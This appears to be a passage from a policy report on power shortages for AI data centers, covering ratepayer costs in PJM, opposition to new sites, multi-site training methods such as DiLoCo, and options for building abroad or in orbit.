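| Harvard and Penn | Retail prices, data centers added 2020–2025 | Households pay $1.70 more per MWh |
| Monitoring Analytics | Cost of PJM's auctions, early 2026 | $10.48 more per MWh, wholesale |
| Cornell | Infrastructure costs in four grids, 2025 | Data centers paid 38% |

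These results are compatible because they cover different times, places and customers. The Berkeley and Harvard–Penn studies mostly cover years before PJM's auction costs tripled. A state's average price can fall without helping households if data centers pay a lower rate than other customers and use a growing share of the electricity. Data centers can pay less than half of the new costs without raising other customers' bills if they pay enough toward existing costs.

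For a home that uses about 8.8 megawatt-hours a year, the Harvard–Penn estimate comes to $15 a year, and the monitor's comes to $92 if utilities pass on the full cost. The higher figure is probably a better guide to the next few years in PJM's territory, where promised data centers far exceed the plants in development. The lower one may be right where the grid has spare capacity.

Customers may also be paying for data centers that nobody will build, because the auctions count forecast demand. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that in November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

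### What the companies offer

Several companies have promised to pay the electricity costs their data centers create. Early in 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to cover price increases the sites cause.

The companies can afford this. The $5.13 billion that data centers didn't pay in the Cornell study is less than 1% of what the five largest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026.

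A data center that pays its own bill can still raise everyone else's. Suppose existing customers need 100 GW of capacity, at an auction price of $100 per megawatt per day. Data centers then add 5 GW of demand, and the price rises to $150. They pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity, while the other customers pay an extra $5 million a day. A company that wanted to leave other customers no worse off would have to pay both amounts. Anthropic's promise to cover price increases addresses this in principle, but it is hard to determine how much of a regional price rise any one company caused.

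Special tariffs have a similar gap. AEP Ohio's rules protect other customers if a developer asks for power and then leaves, but the rules don't lower the auction price if the developer stays. Federal regulators haven't settled who pays for transmission either. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order to PJM doesn't address how to divide the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

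Monitoring Analytics proposes buying capacity for data centers in a separate auction, so that they would pay the full cost of the new plants. It has also called for requiring data centers to bring their own generation, as E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* reports. PJM is responding by extending its price caps, expanding transmission and changing its market rules. Price caps help households now but weaken the incentive to build the plants that would end the shortage.

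Generating their own electricity does the most to keep data centers from bidding up the price of other people's power. But most sites that do this still need a grid connection, as Christopher Knittel of MIT points out in the New York Times' *Data centers and your power bill*, and the cost of the utility's investments can add up quickly. On-site gas plants also bring noise and pollution closer to neighbors, who may object to these more than to higher bills.

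### Whether projects stop or move

So far, opposition seems to move data centers more than it reduces their number. Darbro, writing for a sustainability forum at the University of Chicago, reports that 67% of planned US data centers are in rural areas and 39% are in areas that have none yet. Developers also want cheap land and available power, so these figures don't show how much of the shift is due to opposition. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists local opposition, equipment shortages and skilled labor shortages as threats to even high-profile projects.

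Frontier training is unusually hard to stop one town at a time, because the US has more than 3,000 counties and a developer needs only one or a few that have enough power and are willing to host it. The developer can also afford to offer residents large sums. A finished 1 GW site costs about $22 million a day even when idle, so paying $1,000 to each of 20,000 households would cost less than one idle day.

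The infrastructure around a site is harder to move than the site itself. A new power line or gas pipeline may have to cross counties that get none of the tax revenue, and one refusal can hold up the whole route. A project that loses its site late also loses its place in the queue for a grid connection. Opposition could therefore add a year or more to individual projects, and counts of bans would not include these delays.

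State governments are a more serious threat to developers than towns are. If Texas adopted Delaware's rule, developers would lose much of the land where they plan to build multi-gigawatt sites with on-site gas. So far, Texas has instead used its connection rules to accommodate developers. Democrats won the Texas House in November and Republicans kept the state Senate, but neither result shows that legislators want to turn developers away.

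Only a national measure would block new data centers in all the counties willing to host them. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the votes, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". But congressional hearings don't stop construction, and President Trump, whose administration wants faster connections for data centers, could veto a moratorium. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

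A national rule that new data centers must supply their own power seems more likely, since it would address the complaint about bills without banning anything. It would hold back AI as a whole, because on-site plants might provide only 30 to 60 GW by the end of 2030, while US AI data centers could need 100 GW. The largest training runs would be less affected, since 30 GW is enough for several 4 GW sites. If the rule also required clean power, as Delaware's does, it would exclude most of that on-site capacity and give developers a much stronger reason to build abroad.

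## Splitting one training run across several sites

The largest training run in 2030 may need 4 GW or more. Some developers want to build single sites that large, but none of the planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking would exceed 3 GW. A developer could instead link two 2 GW sites to do the same work as a single 4 GW site.

Ten sites of 1 GW are also much easier to supply than one of 10 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, gives several reasons. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the US carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW site on the grid would need more than one of them. A smaller site can often use spare capacity at an existing power plant. Utilities also worry that a huge customer might go bankrupt after they have built infrastructure to serve it, and they could replace a 1 GW customer more easily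 than a 10 GW one.

Koley and Singh (2026) point out in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that data is far easier to move than electricity. They write that Google spreads AI work across campuses to overcome "the power limitations of any single site".

### What has to travel between sites

The simplest way to split a run is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. The sites then repeat the same cycle, usually more than a hundred thousand times:

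1. Each site processes its own share of a batch of training data.
2. It calculates a gradient, which lists how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to reduce its errors.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

A gradient has one number for each parameter, so the amount of data to send depends on the size of the model. The time for each exchange is roughly:

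exchange time = fiber length ÷ speed of light in fiber + gradient size ÷ bandwidth

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 1,000 km adds only 5 milliseconds. A developer can do little to shorten that delay, but it can add bandwidth by laying more fiber. If there is too little bandwidth, the chips sit idle whenever the sites exchange data.

### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

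Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW training run to see whether exchanging data between sites would take too long. It picked 23 gas plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers.

Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they could perform 5×10^28 FLOP, 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed the sites would train a single model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (word fragments).

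The sites can't avoid frequent exchanges by using enormous batches, because beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI put that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps:

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

At 16 bits per parameter, each gradient is about 1.15 petabits (million billion bits). Epoch AI gave each link a bandwidth of 6 petabits per second:

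1.15 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds to send the gradient

0.19 + 0.024 seconds of travel time ≈ 0.22 seconds per exchange

Exchanging gradients between sites takes less than 5% of the time for a step, so it would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The delay would be shorter if the sites began sending parts of the gradient before they had calculated the rest.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. If the links had only MAREA's capacity, each exchange would take almost six seconds and the run would last more than twice as long. The six-petabit network would still be a small part of the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion, and the server racks another $150 billion.

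The design's power supply is much less convincing than its network. The 23 plants have almost exactly 10 GW of spare capacity in total, and the data centers would need all of it. The plants have this capacity because their owners keep them for peak demand. The largest, in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. The data centers would therefore have to cut their use at peak times or leave the grid short of power. Most of the plants are also in states that PJM serves, where capacity is already scarce. Epoch AI admits that these plants are unlikely to have that much power available.

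Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first and to split runs only when they have no other option, probably at scales above 10 GW. A split run has more links that can fail, needs more complicated software, and requires permits in many places. A future training method might also require faster communication than long-distance fiber allows.

Developers' plans since then partly support this prediction. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. SemiAnalysis now reports that many developers plan sites in Texas of 5 GW or more, with on-site power. If they succeed, they will have less need to split training runs.

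### Exchanging data less often

Developers can also send less data between sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone, often for about 100 steps. The sites then average their total changes and apply the result to every copy. They also carry over part of the previous update, which works better than averaging alone.

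With 100 local steps, the sites in the 10 GW design would exchange data every eight minutes instead of every five seconds. If they sent it continuously in the background, each link would need about 2.4 terabits per second, 2,500 times less than in the original design. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and shortens each number it sends to 4 bits.

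Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated such exchanges over long-distance fiber. Over 1,000 km, a single wavelength of light could carry 158 billion 5-bit values per second, enough to deliver an update for all 72 trillion parameters in just under eight minutes. Epoch AI's design uses about 7,700 wavelengths per link. Reddy found that 5 bits were enough for a model with 22,000 parameters, but a frontier model may need more.

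DiLoCo's main drawback is lower model quality. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them doesn't fully recover what one continuously synchronized model would have learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training with a few sites, but that quality falls as developers add sites or local steps without adding compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group of chips to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

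A 10 GW run with that loss would be equivalent to a run of only about 6.7 GW without it. A company that can spend $240 billion on sites and servers would do much better to spend another $410 million on fiber. DiLoCo makes more sense where fast links are unavailable, or where sites often fail or lose power.

### The largest tests

More recent experiments suggest that the loss in quality can be very small. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips works at its own pace. A central program merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for the slowest group. The method also changes how the program averages updates. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched those trained the ordinary way. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives average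 benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the ordinary one.

| Test | Parameters | Locations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart | – |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Undisclosed | Several data centers | 93% of time spent on useful training |
| Templar, late 2025 | 72 billion | Many computers on the internet | Still training in December 2025 |
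| Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |

Nvidia and Google synchronized the sites at every training step, while the other two runs used methods from the DiLoCo family. The 12-billion-parameter run needed links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide.

None of the DiLoCo tests came close to a frontier run. In their longest comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3×10^22 FLOP, or 1/17,000 of Grok 4's training compute. They find that DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their largest model is still very small by frontier standards.

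For a developer short of power, being able to keep training when a group drops out could be more useful than the savings on fiber. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time. Google's existing method, which pauses briefly and then continues without the failed chips, did so 58% of the time. If a grid operator told one site to cut its power, the other sites could keep training, and the interrupted site could rejoin later.

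The researchers also tested a run that started with four groups of chips and added up to twelve more for part of each simulated day. The run finished in 62% of the original time with no loss of quality, while ordinary training took 80%. A developer could use this method to train on chips that serve users during the day and are free at night.

### Adapting to each site's power

*PowerScale* (Mehboob, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for sites whose available power changes during a run. The system groups nearby sites into clusters. Sites within a cluster synchronize often, and each cluster sends a combined update to a central computer without waiting for the others. When a site's power drops, its chips slow down and would delay the whole cluster, so the system can move the site to another cluster. Clusters also send updates less often late in training, when the model is changing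 more slowly.

In an emulation of 100 sites, PowerScale used up to 3.9 times less energy than systems in which every site reports directly to the center, and it reached the same accuracy at least as quickly. But the researchers trained only small models, which recognized images or predicted the next character in a text.

A frontier run could not save nearly as much. PowerScale saves only the energy that chips use while they communicate or wait, not the energy they use for calculations. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, communication adds at most 5% to the run, so eliminating it would save no more than a few percent of the energy. The regrouping could still help a developer whose sites lose power at different times.

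### What Google and Microsoft have done

Google has split training runs across sites since at least 2023. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the company trained Gemini Ultra this way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later model, describes training on several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, synchronized at every step. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% useful training time for the Gemini 2.5 run. The smaller Gemini 1.0 run had reached 97%.

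These runs don't show that splitting works at multi-gigawatt scale. Epoch AI estimates that the Gemini 2.5 run drew only 20 to 200 MW, and suspects that the chips were in a few neighboring buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says Google also has data centers about 100 km apart in Iowa and Nebraska. In April 2026, Google Cloud said it could connect more than a million chips at several sites into one training cluster, but it was describing a capability, not a completed run.

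Microsoft has linked sites much farther apart. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, is about 700 miles from the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company installed over 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year.

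Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, said that developers need to be able to train across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft did not name any model trained at both sites in its announcement. The first Wisconsin data center officially opened in June 2026, according to ServerNews (2026), so the company has had only about half a year to try.

Epoch AI estimates that the two sites will together have about 2.9 GW of IT power by mid-2028, or 3.5 to 4 GW including cooling and losses. Together they could supply roughly the low end of the power forecast for the largest training run in 2030, though neither site would have 4 GW on its own.

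### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Epoch AI assumed in its 10 GW design that the whole run would be pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at problems, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Generating attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication between sites. Each site needs a recent copy of the model but can otherwise work alone and send back finished attempts. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text. The sites that generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients, because only the chips that update the model use them.

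Sites need new copies of the model as it improves, but developers often let those copies fall two to five updates behind, so a site can keep working while the next version arrives. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes about 27 minutes to send over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. That would be too slow for an exchange at every pretraining step, but may be acceptable when the model's attempts at a task take a long time.

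Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, used this approach for the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers took part, and generating attempts used four times as much computing as updating the model. If a 4 GW run had the same ratio and power use were proportional to computing, the site that updates the model would need only 0.8 GW, and the other 3.2 GW could be almost anywhere. The ratio will vary, and a frontier run also includes pretraining, but if reinforcement learning made up a growing share of the run, the demand for power would be much easier to spread across sites.

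Training over the internet is still unlikely to rival training in the largest data centers. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed pretraining runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Epoch expects frontier companies to keep using their own data centers, which are more efficient.

### Local shortages and total supply

Splitting a training run across ten 1 GW sites takes as much power as running it at one 10 GW site, and usually about as much generating equipment. It may take more if the developer uses a method that lowers model quality. For example, making up for a 1.5-fold loss of effective compute would take 50% more energy on the same chips.

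Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer use spare power scattered across the country. S&P Global estimates that the US has 70 GW of excess capacity, which would be more than enough for the largest run in 2030, even though no single place could supply it. The developer would still have to compete for that power with other users, including other data centers.

Splitting training runs across sites helps the rest of the AI industry much less. Companies already spread inference and experiments over many sites, so most of the 100 GW that US AI data centers could need by the end of the decade doesn't have to be in one place. If the country as a whole runs short of electricity, connecting more American data centers won't help, and developers will need new power plants or sites in other countries.

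## Building the clusters abroad

A developer that can't get power in the US can look for it abroad. To train a frontier model there, it needs a site with several gigawatts of power, permission from the US government to send chips to it, and a host it trusts with its newest model.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries. Chips make up most of the cost and sell for about the same price everywhere, so the countries' ranking depends mainly on how soon a site can open. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) came first, with the US 3.5% behind. If US projects took a year longer, the US would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

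A US shortage would therefore give developers only a weak reason to build abroad. In the same model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, so a developer could reasonably ignore the ranking if it expected to earn slightly more at home. The researchers also point out that 100 MW is too small for frontier training. A country that can connect 100 MW quickly may take much longer to connect 4 GW.

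### Where the power is

The times in this table come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues and run from a project's approval to its first operation. They exclude any effect of the 2026 Iran war. The electricity figures for Canada and the Nordic countries are approximate.

| Destination | Electricity generated in 2023 | Time to open a 100 MW site | Access to US chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 4,300 TWh | 24 months | Unrestricted |
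| Gulf states | 800 TWh | 22 months (UAE) | Needs US licenses |
| Canada | About 600 TWh | 2–3 years | Few restrictions |
| Nordic countries | About 450 TWh | 2–3 years (Finland) | Few restrictions |
| India | 1,900 TWh | 2–3 years | Few restrictions |
| China | 9,500 TWh | – | US bars the best chips |

A 4 GW site running at full load uses 35 TWh a year. That is less than 1% of US generation, about 4% of the Gulf states', 6% of Canada's and 8% of the Nordic countries'. Each of the three foreign regions could probably power one or two such sites, but none could take over the whole US buildout. US AI data centers might need 100 GW by the end of the decade, which would amount to more electricity than all the Gulf states generate.

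Canada has large hydroelectric resources. Developers are turning to the Nordic countries as power runs short in Europe's older data center markets. Morgan Lewis' *The New AI Corridor* (2026) lists hydropower, surplus renewable energy, natural cooling and political stability among the region's attractions. Climate matters less than delay in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, where a hot climate costs a 100 MW site $60 million over its lifetime compared with Finland, and a year's delay costs about $550 million. Finland's grid has transmission bottlenecks, which would be a bigger problem for a 4 GW site than for a small one.

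The rest of Europe has little to offer frontier developers yet. Its major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but more than a year after it announced the program, nobody had started building one. Opening a site in Germany takes 42 months. France has done more to save time by choosing sites in advance, including four near power stations where a data center could connect almost immediately.

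Southeast Asia is another possible destination. The large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks include two in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas.

### What the Gulf has built

The largest foreign project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced it as a 5 GW campus with a 1 GW first phase. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

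No part of Stargate UAE was running as of November 18, according to the latest version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. In early December, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity. Construction took about 18 months from the start of land clearing in June 2025. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now in commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before computing starts. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase will reach 1 GW in January 2028, but its last satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear evidence of work on further buildings.

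Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, told Semafor in 2025 that it planned 1.9 GW of new capacity by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034 (Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*). Its biggest project is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes a 1.5 GW campus where builders have started work on the first 100 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned total of 360 MW, which may be an early stage of the same campus. The first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW.

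| Project | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | First 200 MW built and in testing |
| Khazna's Ajman site, UAE | 100 MW | Due in December, over a year late |
| Humain, Oxagon | 360 MW to 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction; opens in phases from late 2027 |
| Humain, Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, possibly 200 MW | Humain is seeking a builder |
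| Humain and xAI | More than 500 MW | Framework agreement |

CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8 to 10 GW. The projects in the table account for most of that, but builders have finished or started only about 400 MW. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that pace, when Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW in January 2028, the largest US site will have more than twice its capacity.

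Saudi Arabia is preparing grid capacity before it has the chips to use it. In November, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million of this is for GPUs that would use about 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 GW. Nexithon interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that substations take years to build, so anyone who wants a gigawatt later has to order them now.

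### How many chips the US allows

Power and buildings are of little use to a frontier developer if the US doesn't license the chips. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year for Stargate UAE. That allowance can be converted into megawatts:

- At the Abilene site in Texas, an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips drew a little over 200 MW, or about 2 kW each.
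- Humain's latest deal with Nvidia covers about 27,000 newer GPUs and 84 MW of capacity, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kW each.

One year's allowance of 100,000 chips would fill roughly 200 to 310 MW of capacity. The first two buildings would use most or all of that, and the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE would need another two and a half to four years of allowances. Reaching 1 GW by January 2028 would therefore take more licenses than the reports describe. Filling a 4 GW site at the reported rate would take 13 to 20 years.

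The limit is political, so the US could raise it quickly. The US has already used licenses to bargain. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If a power shortage in the US left many American chips idle, the companies that owned them would have a strong reason to lobby for more licenses.

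### Who controls the computing

The US government's main worry about foreign sites is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. A training site has to hold the newest weights, often months before the public can use the model. Splitting the run across countries doesn't solve this, because sites that generate attempts for reinforcement learning also need recent copies. The problem is worse in the Gulf than in Canada or Norway, because Gulf governments have ties to China that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as uncomfortably close.

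A cautious developer could train in the US and use foreign sites to run models it has already released. Those weights are valuable too, but a thief would get an older model. Running released models abroad would also free power in the US for training.

American companies own most AI chips, wherever the chips are located. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Gulf projects are changing this pattern somewhat. G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE and rent them to OpenAI. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that an unnamed US customer will use 50 MW of Humain's 84 MW.

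A US company that rents a foreign site still decides what to train there. But the host government can tax the site, inspect it, or require the operator to work with local partners. It could also cut off the power in a dispute, which would do far more damage to a frontier developer than to most tenants.

Gulf states can offer money as well as electricity. Epoch AI's April newsletter on the war, discussed below, suggests that companies may plan data centers there partly to build ties with investors. This would explain why they build in a region where power isn't especially cheap. The Next Web puts the pre-war industrial price in the Gulf at around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe. Epoch AI's cost model for a US site uses 8.3 cents.

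### What the Iran war changed

The US and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Stargate site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

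The Straits Times reports that the UAE is now likely to spread the rest of the 5 GW across the country instead of building it all on one campus. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. G42 says work is going as planned, and the first two buildings opened for testing roughly when Epoch AI expected, so the war seems to have barely delayed the first phase. A large training run could still use several of the later sites together, since the UAE is small enough to link them with short fiber connections. But each site would need its own power lines and protection, which will take time and money.

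Insurance has also become much more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war coverage in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million. They then tested two scenarios:

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-computing construction costs | Yearly war insurance | UAE site's value compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
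| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital cost | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital cost | 7.8% lower |

These estimates leave out the chance that a missile destroys the chips. A 1 GW site holds about $30 billion of computing hardware, so a developer might not build there even if the expected return looked good.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 10, 2026) explains that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Gas prices rose by around 70% in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the US, which produces more gas than it uses. US export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more of its gas. The war therefore made the US look better to developers choosing between countries.

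Epoch AI expected data centers already running in Europe and Asia to keep operating, because power is a small part of their costs. Planned sites were more at risk, since a 10% to 20% increase in total cost could be enough to stop some of them. A long war could also have interrupted chip production in Taiwan and South Korea, which both get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, spent less than 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity and could have paid far higher prices.

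Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf money might matter more than the damage to data centers. The region's main sovereign wealth funds hold over $5 trillion, but a long closure would reduce the oil income that funds them. So far, they seem to have kept investing. In November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that regional funds were discussing a role in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) had argued in May that the Gulf's AI ambitions were not over, and events since then support that view.

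The more lasting objection to the Gulf is that its economy and workforce are small. The region produces about 2% of the world's economic output. Even before accounting for the effects of the war, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would host more than 10% of the world's AI data centers.

### China has the power but not the chips

If electricity were the main limit on AI everywhere, China should have the largest data centers. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China generated a third as much electricity as the US in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. By Anthropic's count, China added 400 GW of capacity in a year. Even if all of it were solar, which PJM counts at 13% of rated capacity, China would have gained 52 GW of effective capacity. SemiAnalysis expects the US to gain about 15 GW a year.

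Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suggests that this advantage hasn't been enough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the largest US site, has 1.48 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has only 5.5% as much computing capacity, though it has 14% as much power.

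Those percentages differ because of the chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Colossus 2 gets about 1,180, so Huawei needs roughly two and a half times as much power for the same computing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next large building to add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt, so it won't close the gap.

Huawei also took longer to build. Workers started clearing land in October 2023, and the site had only 42 MW running 20 months later, while Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in 16 months. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that about 76% of the racks at Horinger are in use, based on a reported figure for the surrounding area. Empty racks could mean weak demand, but they could also mean that Huawei had more space and power than chips.

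National production figures point the same way. China made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the US in 2025, by the estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give, and they expect 1% to 2% in 2026. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain what holds production back:

- **Chipmaking equipment.** Export controls keep the best machines out of China. Fewer than half of the chips from its leading manufacturer, SMIC, reportedly worked, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology.
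- **Software.** Developers complain that Huawei's programming tools are unstable and poorly documented, while Nvidia's have had over fifteen years of refinement. Some Chinese companies therefore run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei's target for 2025 was reportedly 400,000 chips. If each used 2 kW, together they would draw 0.8 GW. At its recent pace, China could add that much rated generating capacity in less than a day, or that much reliable capacity in about a week if only 13% of rated capacity were reliable.

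The Horinger site and the production figures both suggest that where power is plentiful, the supply of chips becomes the limit. Horinger is a single site, though, and other Chinese developers may have larger ones or rent chips abroad, and many still use Nvidia hardware. If the US loosened its export controls, or if Chinese chip factories caught up, China could probably power multi-gigawatt training sites sooner than any other country.

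### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid altogether by putting data centers in space. A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and has no neighbors to object to it. Google's Project Suncatcher would use lasers to link satellites carrying its AI chips, and SpaceX and the startup Starcloud have also proposed orbital data centers.

Launch costs are the first problem. If a satellite weighed 10 kg for each kilowatt it supplied to its computers, which is optimistic, a 1 GW data center would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $15 billion, the same as 25 years of grid electricity for a site on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, the price Google thinks rockets might reach by the mid-2030s, it would cost $2 billion, or a little over three years of electricity.

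Cooling is the second problem. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. A radiator panel at 60°C emits about 1.25 kW per square meter from its two sides combined. A 1 GW data center would need at least 0.8 square kilometers of these panels, as well as about 3 square kilometers of solar panels. Technicians also couldn't easily replace failed chips. Orbital data centers are very unlikely to supply gigawatts for training by 2030, though none of these problems makes them impossible.

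### How much foreign sites could absorb by 2030

McKinsey expects the US to be 30 to 55 GW short of power in 2030. Other countries could take on part of that load, and a rough estimate of how much starts with the 30 GW that all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. The US had about 75% of the world's large AI clusters and China 14%, which leaves about 11%, or 3.3 GW, elsewhere. If that grows by 40% to 60% a year, it will reach 18 to 35 GW by the end of 2030. Local companies and governments will want much of it. If US developers get a third, they will have 6 to 12 GW abroad. The midpoint of that range is around a fifth of the midpoint of McKinsey's projected shortfall.

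The true figure could easily be half or twice that. Developers would have built some of these sites even without a shortage, which makes the estimate too high. But a severe US shortage would leave some chips without power there, and foreign sites might then grow faster than 60% a year. The Gulf would probably supply 2 to 4 GW of the total, since Humain's target is 1.9 GW and Stargate UAE should have 1 GW.

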